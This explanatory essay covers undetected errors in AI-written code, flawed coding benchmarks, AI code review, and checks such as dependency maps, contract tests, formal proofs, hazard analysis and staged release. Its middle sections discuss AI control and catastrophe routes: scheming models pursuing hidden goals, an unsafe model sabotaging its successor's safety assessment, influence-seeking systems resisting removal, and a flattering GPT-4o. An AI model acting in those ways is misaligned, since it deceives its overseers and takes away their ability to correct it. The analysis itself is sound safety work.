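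OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a search for faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and AI agents then investigated each of these several times. The agents had plenty to check against, since they could run the tests, read the surrounding code and study how various models had failed. A researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks. OpenAI concludes that flaws in evaluations have recently become easier to find because better models can inspect tests and patches more deeply and consistently.

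That is probably true, and it is a real benefit of more capable models, since tests that let bad code through can cause subtle failures. But OpenAI did not run the same audit with older models, so the audit doesn't show how large the improvement is. Five experienced engineers also examined each of the 286 flagged tasks and judged 249 to be broken. The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that cover too little of the requested feature, which allow an incomplete fix to pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group examined the tasks that the filter had passed.

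### Comments and approvals

Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI reviewers advise a person rather than decide alone, because even their best systems missed two thirds of the defects. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), Anthropic's review agents work this way, commenting on nearly every internal pull request but approving none. GitHub's review agent, by contrast, can approve pull requests.

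Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests. Decisions were sometimes faster when agents took part, but the reviews were not better. Most of this evidence probably comes from models weaker than Claude Opus 5, so it may understate how much the newest reviewers could help.

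*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should check every proposed change automatically, with human approval kept for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code. This would relieve maintainers who can't keep up, and for many routine changes the alternative is no review at all. But somebody has to sort the changes first, and a pull request that deletes one line to make a list function faster would look routine to almost anyone who didn't know about the payment check.

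## How undetected errors could lead to catastrophe

The flattering version of GPT-4o and the fault in Microsoft's email system affected huge numbers of people, but engineers undid both. A subtle failure becomes a catastrophe only if the damage is very large and nobody can reverse it. Researchers have described several ways this might happen. None has happened in full, so they are supported only by arguments, some arithmetic, and smaller accidents that resemble parts of them.

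### When the measure improves and the goal does not

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) presents two alternatives to the familiar picture of a malicious AI that suddenly seizes power. The first unfolds slowly. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful for goals that people can measure quickly, but it helps much less with goals that are hard to measure. For example, a campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to find out whether voting for her would bring about the kind of society Bob wants.

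One of Christiano's examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Suppose a city asks an AI system to reduce burglaries and judges it by the number of police reports. The system tries many small changes to how the police work and keeps those that lower the number. One is a longer online reporting form, which makes some victims give up.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
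| Burglaries | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Share that victims report | 80% | 60% |
| Reported burglaries | 800 | 630 |

Reports fall by 21% while burglaries rise by 5%. The change passed the city's only check, and nobody meant to mislead anyone.

The city could discover the problem by asking a random sample of residents if they had been burgled. Christiano expects corrections like this to work for a while. But as society grows more complicated, people may become unable to work them out. They would then give that job to AI systems too, and again judge the results by something easy to measure. Companies, police forces and legislatures could all report success while people gradually lost the ability to steer them.

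This scenario could happen without any single large error, but three other conditions would have to hold. Measures would have to drift away from goals in many important institutions at once, independent checks such as the residents' survey would have to fail or fall out of use, and competition would have to be strong enough to put any country that slows down at a serious disadvantage.

Institutions have always coped with bad measures, and Christiano concedes that the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. People would actually get richer for a time. This makes the scenario hard to test, because for years a society that is losing control would look like one that merely has some misleading statistics. The GPT-4o episode is an example of the first step, since users still approved of the model's answers as it became less honest. But OpenAI noticed within days, which is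 evidence that such errors can still be corrected.

### Assessing a system that nobody can safely test

The measurement problem is most serious when researchers are trying to measure whether an AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents and human researchers together study the next, more capable model. If the results are good enough, the company deploys that model, which then helps assess its successor, and so on.

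Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence into a judgement of how likely an AI system is to be safe. Here "safe" means that the new model is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment could be a formal document or just one expert's opinion. It has to be calibrated as well as reassuring, so that if a company rated 100 models as 99% likely to be safe, about 99 of them would be.

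Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, so the failure they describe is an honest mistake about whether the next model is scheming. The danger arises when the research appears to have succeeded but has not. If the agents find no way to make the new model safe, the company knows that the research has failed and can hold the model back.

An engineer can test a list function by calling it, but a company can't directly observe whether a powerful model would do serious harm without giving it the opportunity. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, probes that read a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge what the results imply for the real system. A model that answers honestly in a test might behave differently once it controls a company's servers, much as the payment check worked in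 tests that used a short, sorted list.

An assessment can fail because one of its studies is wrong. The damage is greater if the mistake is in a measure that other studies use. If agents invent a flawed honesty score and other agents spend months training models to do well on it, all of that work has the same flaw. An assessment can also fail when every study is sound but someone combines them incorrectly.

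### Ten studies with one assumption in common

Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and it passes all ten studies of its safety. A safe model always passes a study, and an unsafe one passes each study with probability 1/2.

If the studies are independent, an unsafe model passes all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. The remaining chance of danger is

(0.5 × 1/1,024) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/1,024) = 1/1,025 ≈ 0.1%.

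Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, an unsafe model passes every study. The probability that an unsafe model passes all ten is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.101,

and the remaining chance of danger is

(0.5 × 0.101) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.101) ≈ 9.2%.

That is more than ninety times as high, although the ten results are the same in both cases. Adding more studies of the same kind barely helps.

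| Studies that all report "safe" | Chance of danger if they are independent | Chance of danger with a 10% doubt about a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 35.5% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

An eleventh study that did not depend on the assumption would cut the danger from 9.2% to 4.8%, a larger reduction than a thousand more studies that did depend on it could achieve. Examining the assumption itself would help even more. If researchers could reduce the doubt about it from 10% to 1%, the danger after ten studies would be about 1.1%.

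The calculation is easy because it assigns a probability to the assumption being wrong. In real research, people may not have noticed the assumption at all. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. Papers can also share a weakness because the agents that wrote them had the same training, or because the human reviewers have the same biases.

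Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal that their errors are linked. Three studies can each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between the errors of any two, yet all be wrong together twice as often as independent studies would be. These links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

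Human research has the same faults, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. Ten papers by people can share an assumption, and the combined risk is calculated the same way whoever wrote them. To show that AI research is riskier, one must also show that its errors are more alike or harder to spot than human errors. There is some evidence for both on other tasks, but it doesn't settle how AI and human safety research would compare.

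Volume is a simpler difference. A team can list the assumptions behind ten papers, but probably not those behind 10,000. An agent could pick out the few most important papers, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement.

### Why safety research may not correct itself

Later work exposes many scientific mistakes, but it does so more reliably in some fields than in others. Physicists can usually test a hypothesis, but psychologists often can't test one with much confidence, and Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of correction less effective in psychology.

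Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes three kinds of safety research that differ in how they can be checked. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on tests. Some is like ordinary experimental science, where researchers can check an interpretation against new data. The rest is what he calls conceptual research, which people judge mainly by thinking about it, as in philosophy. Whether good behaviour in today's tests will carry over to a much more capable model is partly a conceptual question. Carlsmith points out that experts still disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so their approval is a weak guide.

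He is still fairly hopeful. People have a good record of judging experimental work, so AI systems could do much of it first, including experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. The AI would only need to match the best human researchers, so its work would be easier to judge than a superintelligence's. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve these evaluation problems, because they face similar ones in biology and business strategy, which they want to automate.

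The solutions may come too late, though, if companies automate AI research long before they automate biology. A company that loses time and money on a training run ruined by a flawed idea can also try again, but it may not get another try if a flawed safety case leads it to release a dangerous model. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that capability can be measured by real-world results such as revenue, while alignment can be assessed only by fallible human judgement.

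In *Anti slop interventions*, Abram Demski (2025) discusses the kind of research that could cause such a mistake, using "slop" to mean work that is convincing but wrong. Demski watched a developer try a tool meant to build whole applications from a single prompt. It seemed like magic at first, but over the next few hours the developer lost enthusiasm and decided that the tool had been optimised for the simple examples people try first. Demski expects later systems to keep up a good impression for days or weeks, and eventually for months or years, with the underlying weakness still unfixed.

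A commenter objected that an AI that produces slop is simply a weak AI. If its safety ideas sound good but don't work, the commenter argued, its ideas for building more powerful AI should be just as useless, so no dangerous successor would appear. Demski replied that a company can quickly test whether a change raises a model's score, and discard the changes that fail, but can't quickly test their long-term effects. The same AI could therefore help make models more capable and still give bad advice about the long-term consequences.

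The commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if companies are determined to build a more powerful system, it may hardly matter whether their AI says "I don't know" or gives a convincing wrong answer. Demski accepts that his position depends partly on companies being willing to stop when their own AI is unsure. If they are willing, an AI that says "I don't know" could prevent a disaster that slop could cause.

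### How much of the research Claude already leads

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, "leads" is the second-highest of six levels and means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people overseeing it. None of the measured work had reached the top level, full autonomy. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

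The estimate covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so it doesn't show how much of the safety research Claude leads, let alone how much of any safety assessment. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives a partial indication. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. Both figures are conservative because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

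About 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system reviewed the records afterwards, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. This kind of screening may well stop an agent from deleting the wrong files, but it seems much less likely to catch one that runs a permitted experiment and draws too confident a conclusion from it.

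Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Outside evaluation has limits too. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check how well the evidence supports them. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, so even those who saw it had to make a judgement.

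*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a first test of whether agents can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers, which is evidence that agents remain far from running research by themselves. For now, experts can often recognise poor AI research. The test provides less evidence about a later stage, when agents write papers good enough to be accepted and reviewers miss the errors that remain.

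The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports Anthropic's warning that such errors might accumulate if AI fully builds its own successors. Misalignment that is rare at first might become more common and harder to understand, until people lose control of the systems. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues consider, an unsafe model that passed its assessment through an honest mistake would help to assess the next model. It could then sabotage that assessment.

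### The same fault in many systems

A catastrophe could also start with ordinary software. If thousands of organisations use the same model for similar jobs, a mistake it makes consistently will turn up in many of their programs.

Suppose unrelated companies ask a model for code that sets a renewal date one year ahead. The model's code keeps the day and month and adds 1 to the year, which passes tests with ordinary dates. On 29 February 2028, the code computes a renewal date of 29 February 2029, which doesn't exist, and programs at these companies crash on the same day.

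An average failure rate does not show the risk of many systems failing together. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a certain fault in their program for ordering medicines. On average, one hospital will have the fault, whether or not the faults are independent. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more hospitals have it is below one in a million, and the others can take in patients. But if the same model wrote all 100 programs and makes the mistake either everywhere or nowhere, there is a 1% chance that every hospital has the fault, which could leave patients with nowhere else to go.

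Some steps in this route have already happened. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. This shows that a fault in a single AI product can pass its developer's checks and reach patients. However, the tool did not write software, and the paper describes poor predictions rather than many hospitals failing at once.

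Microsoft's email outage shows how copies of one defect can bring down servers in many places, although Microsoft has reported no AI cause and all the servers belonged to one company. The rest of the route is conjecture. For one model's repeated mistake to cause a catastrophe across many organisations, several things would have to go wrong together:

- The model makes the same mistake in many important systems.
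- Each organisation's checks miss it.
- Some event sets off the copies before anyone has repaired them.
- The backups have the same fault or can't carry the load.
- The harm continues after engineers have fixed the code.

The first two conditions are plausible because models' mistakes overlap. Most software failures don't meet the last two. The leap-day fault would disrupt the morning, but programmers would soon notice and find it, and many companies could wait a day for their renewal dates. A fault that slowly corrupted medical records and their backups would be worse, because repairing the code would not restore the lost information.

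Christiano's second scenario includes a cascade of this kind. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack pushes some automated systems into conditions they were not trained for. Their failures make conditions stranger for the other systems, and frightened people make mistakes too. His scenario is mainly about AI systems that seek influence, which is a different problem from subtle failure, and the cascade could happen without them. But in his account, this outcome differs from an ordinary disaster because the influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and people can't get rid of them. Without those systems, survivors could in principle rebuild, however terrible the losses.

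Resilience is therefore a strong answer to the shared-fault route. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited by people and organisations. They regard institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For the hospitals, resilience could mean keeping a paper system for ordering medicines and having staff practise using it. These measures help even if nobody predicted the cause of the fault.

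Funding for backup procedures is less certain, because they look wasteful in any year without an emergency. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues for resilience over restrictions on what companies can release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

### When the first visible error is irreversible

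Most harm comes with some warning, from which a company learns what to test next time. Christiano doubts that this will always be enough. Precautions against a large failure may be expensive, and people may refuse to pay for them until a medium-sized failure alarms them. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. This worry applies only if the repairs remove the symptoms and leave the cause, since repairing the cause each time does make a company safer.

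Correction fails when the first error people notice is one they cannot reverse. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described how this could happen if people handed over their work to 100 billion AI systems. Together, the systems would be much more powerful than humans and could stop anyone who tried to remove them. People would also have no other way to get the work done. Even if the systems did not resist, people could not easily switch them off if they no longer knew how to replace them.

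None of the software incidents described so far came close to this. The loss of the Ariane rocket was permanent, but its builders could correct the software before another launch. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models state their intentions or take obviously deceptive actions. The condition should therefore hold very rarely for ordinary software, but it would be far more common among models that can prevent their own removal. If such a model turned out to seek power, mistakenly approving it might be irreversible in most cases.

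There is no measured rate at which undetected errors lead to catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano suggested that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, but immediately said he had made the number up. His estimate also covers every kind of alignment failure, so it can't serve as an estimate for undetected research errors.

A hypothetical example shows what the risk depends on. Suppose companies decide five times whether to deploy models this powerful. Each time there is a 2% chance that they approve an unsafe model by mistake, and half of those mistakes cause irreversible harm. Each decision then carries a 1% risk of irreversible harm, and the risk over all five is 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%. If limits on what a new model can control reduced the irreversible share from a half to a tenth, the total risk would fall to about 1%, even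 if the safety assessments were no better.

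## Checks that test the whole system

Nobody could have told from the deleted line alone that removing the sort would let blocked customers pay. Some checks cover more of the program, or the people and procedures around it, but each depends on something that somebody has to supply. The table lists these checks in roughly the order a change would go through them.

| Method | What somebody must supply | Main cost | Would it catch the missing sort? |
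|---|---|---|---|
| Map of affected tests | Tests that exercise the affected behaviour | Small: the agent searches a text file and runs extra tests | No, but it could lead the agent to the payment check |
| Contract tests | A record of what each caller relies on | Writing and updating the records | Yes, if the record mentions order |
| Tests of dependent programs | Access to those programs, and good tests in them | Computing time and failures to investigate | Only if a test runs both components on accounts blocked out of order |
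| Automated repair | A test that already fails | A few cents per repair with cheap models | No, because no test fails |
| Verdict from outside the agent | Somebody who can recognise a wrong result | Repairs, some of which break other things | Only if somebody notices that account 40 can pay |
| Formal proof | A precise statement of the requirement | Writing the statement and the proof | Yes, if the proof runs from the stored list to the payment |
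| Hazard analysis | People who know the whole system | Their time | Probably, through the tests it leads to |
| Staged release | A measurement that changes when harm occurs | Delay, and harm to the first users | Depends on how many accounts the search misses |

### Choosing tests with a dependency map

Running every test in a large project can take too long, but running only the tests next to the edited file misses distant effects. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, present a tool that gives a coding agent a list of the tests its change could affect:

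1. The tool reads a project's Python files and records which functions call which, which files import which, and which tests exercise which code.
2. For each changed file, it collects the tests that have a direct link to the code, reach it through up to three calls, or depend on the file in some other way.
3. It scores each test by the strength of the link and keeps at most 50 by default.
4. The agent receives the result as a text file, with 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

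The score is 0.7 × w + 0.3 × c, where w is a weight for the kind of link and c is the confidence in it. In the payment program, the list function's own tests have a direct link (w = 0.95, c = 1) and score 0.965. The payment check's tests reach the list function through a call (w = 0.70, c = 0.56) and score 0.658. The agent would run both sets of tests, and both would pass, because the payment check's tests use their own sorted list. The map can't replace a missing test, but it could have led the agent to open the payment check and notice the binary search.

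The main trial used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, compressed to run on consumer hardware. The agent received ordinary instructions, instructions to write tests first, or test-first instructions and the map.

| | Ordinary instructions | Test-first instructions | Test-first instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
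| Old tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one old test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

The share of old tests that broke fell by 70% with the map, but two tasks account for nearly all of the improvement. On one Astropy task, the agent broke all 322 old tests without the map and 12 with it. On another, it broke all 80 without the map and submitted no patch with it. Across all the other tasks, the number of broken tests fell only from 160 to 143. The number of patches that broke something also hardly changed, so the map may have prevented two large failures without making regressions much rarer.

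Alonso and colleagues think the agent submitted fewer patches with the map because it chose not to submit when the map indicated a risk. But it submitted about as few with the test-first instructions alone. Those instructions also led to more broken tests, perhaps because their length left less room for the project's code in the small model's limited input. Stronger models may not have this problem. In a second trial, with 25 tasks and a different small model, the agent broke no old tests with or without the map. It solved eight tasks with the map and six without it, but with so few tasks, the difference could easily be chance.

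No patch in the main trial both solved its task and broke an old test. If this holds generally, a check that blocks harmful patches will rarely block a correct fix. But SWE-bench's usual grader counts a task as solved only if the old tests still pass, so if Alonso and colleagues used its verdicts, no patch could have done both. Their paper defines a solved task by the new tests alone, which would make this a real finding. It may still not apply to stronger models, since agents in BOBA-Bench often fully met a new request but broke older behaviour.

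### Testing components together

A contract test checks that a component does what one of its callers needs. The team responsible for the payment check could write one for the list function. The test would block accounts 40, 10, 30 and 20, fetch the list, and check that it is in the order 10, 20, 30, 40. If it ran on every change to the list function, it would fail as soon as an agent deleted the sort. In terms of assume-guarantee reasoning, a contract test checks whether one component's guarantee meets another's assumption.

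Such tests are quick to run because they don't need the rest of the program. But somebody can record a dependency only if they know about it. Whoever wrote the binary search probably knew that it needs a sorted list, but a programmer whose code happens to rely on the order of a hash table may not realize that it does. A contract can also include too much. If every caller's test required ascending order, including the tests for callers that only count the accounts, nobody could remove the sort even when it was safe.

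Running the full tests of every program that uses a component can reveal undocumented dependencies. It would not have caught the problem with the blocked accounts, because the payment check's tests never call the real list function. Catching that problem takes an integration test, which runs several components together, and the test needs suitable data. If it blocks accounts 10, 20, 30 and 40 in that order, storage returns them already sorted and the test passes.

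A test that blocks the four accounts in random order does better. If it then attempts a payment from one of them, chosen at random, it catches the fault about 42% of the time. Attempting a payment from each of the four adds almost no work and catches the fault in 23 of the 24 possible orders, because the search finds every account only when the list is fully sorted.

Within a single company, these checks mainly require computing time and work to investigate failures, some of which are unrelated to the change. The maintainers of a public library have a harder problem because they can't run the tests of private programs that use it and may not know those programs exist.

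### Repairing what an upgrade broke

A failing test in a dependent program shows that something broke, but often not what. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chat-bot plugin that runs polls about coffee shops. The plugin uses lodash, a JavaScript library, to pick three random items from a list. After lodash is upgraded, the same call ignores the requested number and returns one item. Six of the plugin's tests fail, and their error messages name only the test file.

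Documentation often doesn't help, since an earlier study that they cite found that only 27.7% of such incompatibilities were documented. The full record of what changed between two library versions is usually too long to read. In their benchmark of 100 real breaks, it had a median of 115,866 lines. Their tool, BBCFixer, narrows the search:

1. It runs the failing test with the old library and again with the new one, recording every call into the library and the value it returns.
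2. It picks out the calls whose return values differ and ranks them, putting those from the program's own code first and, among those, the ones in files that the error report mentions. If calls still tie, the earliest comes first.
3. It filters the record of changes, keeping mainly the parts that mention the top-ranked function.
4. It gives the result to a coding agent, which repairs the program.

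With the tool, the agent in the coffee-shop case identified the cause within five steps and had made the one-line repair after 26. Without it, the agent kept editing the function that the failing tests pointed to and ran out of its 100 steps.

Over three rounds of the benchmark, the average success rate rose with the tool from 49.7% to 58.0% for one inexpensive model and from 60.0% to 67.3% for another. Each successful repair cost about 10 cents with the first model and 5 cents with the second, slightly less than without the tool. The tool mostly made agents more consistent. With the second model, agents repaired 76 of the breaks at least once in three tries, compared with 75 without the tool. Stronger models may find the cause without help, but these two seldom looked for it. Without the tool, they consulted neither the upgraded library's code nor its documentation in 61% and 83% of runs,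 respectively.

BBCFixer could not start on the blocked accounts because no test fails. But a team could use the same comparison to look for problems before a release, by running the old and new list functions on a copy of the real data. The old one would return 10, 20, 30, 40 and the new one 40, 10, 30, 20. Somebody would then have to decide whether the difference matters. The written description doesn't mention order, which would suggest that it doesn't. Every intended change in behaviour also produces differences, so a team could soon have more than it can examine.

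### A verdict from outside the agent

A user who tries the new feature may see that it is wrong without knowing why. To find out how much this kind of feedback would help an agent, Cuadron and Gupta repeated the BOBA-Bench runs and told the agent whenever a request left any of the chain's hidden tests failing. The message said that outside verification had failed but did not explain what was wrong. The agent then had one chance to repair the code, in a new conversation, before the next request.

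The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and was clearly larger than chance would explain for seven of the ten models. The share of chains with a regression also rose for every model, by 3 to 9 points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this increase to the new conversation, in which the agent has to work out again how the code fits together before it can fix it.

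More specific information helped much more than repetition. The next table shows the share of failed requests that two models repaired.

| Message to the agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Verification failed", once | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| "Verification failed", up to four times | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| "Verification failed", once, with the names of the failing tests | 44.5% | 37.1% |

Naming the tests in the message also led the agents to change more code. About 12% of repair rounds with named tests broke a test that had been passing, compared with 7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 5% for GPT-6.1 when the message didn't name them.

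In these experiments, the message came from hidden tests and was always right. People and AI reviewers make mistakes, so the researchers also sent false alarms about correct work. They used 100 chains and ran each one in a single conversation. The table shows the share of chains completed.

| Outside check | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 44% |
| No false alarms | 64% | 60% |
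| False alarm on 1 in 10 correct submissions | 64% | 58% |
| False alarm on 3 in 10 | 61% | 46% |
| False alarm on half | 53% | 47% |

Occasional false alarms did little harm, because about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds left the work passing. But when half of the correct submissions set off an alarm, the unnecessary rounds used about a third of all model calls. These rounds were also riskier when each one started in a new conversation. With Claude Opus 5.5 and alarms on half of its correct work, 44% of chains had a regression, compared with 20% with no outside check, and the gain in completed chains disappeared.

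If the GPT models that reviewed BOBA-Bench code produced these messages, they would raise about as many false alarms as the worst case in the table and would also miss some of the real failures.

Cuadron and Gupta advise users to run or try each feature before asking for the next one, and to tell the agent what they saw. At the payment company, reporting that "account 40 is blocked but its payment went through" would give the agent about as much information as the name of a failing test. But somebody would first have to try account 40 rather than account 10, which the search still finds.

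### What a proof covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that, under certain assumptions, a program has a stated property for every input, not just for the examples tested. Mehta writes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that engineers use it for chip designs and that French researchers have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

For the payment program, somebody might prove that the search gives the right answer for every list in ascending order. That proof would still be valid after the agent deleted the sort, since it covers only sorted lists. A proof that no blocked account can pay would also have to show that the list is in order each time the payment check searches it, which is true only because one line sorts the list. Without that line, the proof fails and the agent can't merge the change. A proof checker rejects any step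 that relies on an unproved assumption, including one a human reviewer might forget.

The larger proof still assumes that storage contains every account the company meant to block and that every payment goes through the payment check. If another team adds a second way to pay that skips this check, blocked customers can use it, even though the theorem about the original payment route remains true.

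In October 2026, the company Axiom Math provided strong evidence that AI combined with a strict checker can find errors that people have missed. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians produced the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff rewrote that proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check step by step.

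The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables, and dropped hypotheses, which are conditions a theorem needs but its published statement omits. A dropped hypothesis is like a hidden dependency, because a later argument can cite the theorem exactly as printed and still be wrong. Another 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the published argument for this theorem had a problem, and the new proof takes another route. The classification itself turned out to be correct.

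The agents could make mistakes without endangering the result, because Lean rejects an invalid step however convincing it looks, while an AI reviewer might accept one. But the mathematicians also had a precise statement to prove, whereas the payment company never wrote down that the list must be in order.

Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, so the paper and the code may contain two different proofs. Readers would have been wrong to take the Lean check as confirmation of the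 paper's argument.

Checking that a statement has its intended meaning takes far less work than following its proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists made this check for OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. They said they were satisfied that about a million lines of Lean addressed the right problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

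The checker can have faults too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Kumar then found that the same method could prove any false statement. The fault was in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, and the developers fixed it the day they received the report, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026).

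Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another false proof, which the security company built to demonstrate a bug outside the kernel. One of Lean's text functions returned an empty text according to its logical definition but the whole text when it ran as compiled code, and any statement can be proved from such a contradiction. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions warned anyone who read it, because it included an extra assumption that the compiled code was right. Another safeguard is to check a proof with several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another.

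### Looking for hazards before anyone has specified them

Tests and proofs can't supply a missing requirement, but Leveson's hazard analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), is a method for finding one. It starts from the harm people want to avoid and works back to the ways in which the system could allow it, including ways in which every part does its job. For the payment company, the four steps could go like this:

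1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is money reaching a fraudster. The hazard is a state of the system that could lead to it, here that the company accepts payments from a blocked account.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The fraud team controls the list, the payment check uses the list to accept or refuse payments, and the team receives a daily count of refusals.
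3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or continues too long. Failing to refuse a blocked account is the first kind.
4. **Work out how each could happen.** The payment check might have an old list, an incomplete one, or a correct one that it misreads. The fraud team might not notice, because it hears about refusals but not about blocked accounts that get through.

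The analysts might never think of sorting. But the fourth step shows that nobody would notice if a blocked customer's payment went through. This suggests a new requirement that, after every change, a test should try a payment from every blocked account on a copy of the system. The test would catch the missing sort, an outdated list or an incomplete download without anybody having to predict the cause.

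The analysis takes time from people who understand the whole system, and it can miss a hazard that none of them imagines. It also becomes outdated as the system changes. A company whose agents merge hundreds of changes a day can't repeat the whole analysis for each one, but it can rerun the resulting tests. An AI system could suggest further scenarios, but people would still have to decide which losses matter.

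### Releasing a change in stages

A company can limit the damage from a fault that earlier checks missed by releasing the change to a small share of users, watching what happens, and widening the release if all seems well. If something goes wrong, it restores the old version (a rollback). This method can catch harms that nobody predicted, provided they affect something the company measures.

Suppose the payment company handles 100,000 payments a day, 200 of them from blocked accounts, and sends 1% of payments through the new version. If that version works correctly, it should refuse about two payments a day. One day without a refusal is weak evidence of a fault, because a working version would have such a day about 13.5% of the time (e⁻²). Over a week, a working version would be expected to refuse 14 payments, and the chance of it refusing none is below one in a million, so a week is enough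 to detect a version that refuses nobody.

A smaller fault could go unnoticed. If the list is nearly in order and the search misses only 5% of blocked accounts, the company would see about 13.3 refusals in the trial week instead of 14. After full release it would see about 190 a day instead of 200, but the daily number already varies by about 14 either way by chance. The total shortfall would take about 18 days of full traffic to reach three times the normal variation, and by then about 180 payments that should have been refused would have gone through. A test that tries every blocked account would find the same fault in one run.

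Staged release also works only if harm appears while the company is still monitoring. Microsoft's July fix would have passed a trial of a few weeks. Measurements can even improve when a release is harmful, as they did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

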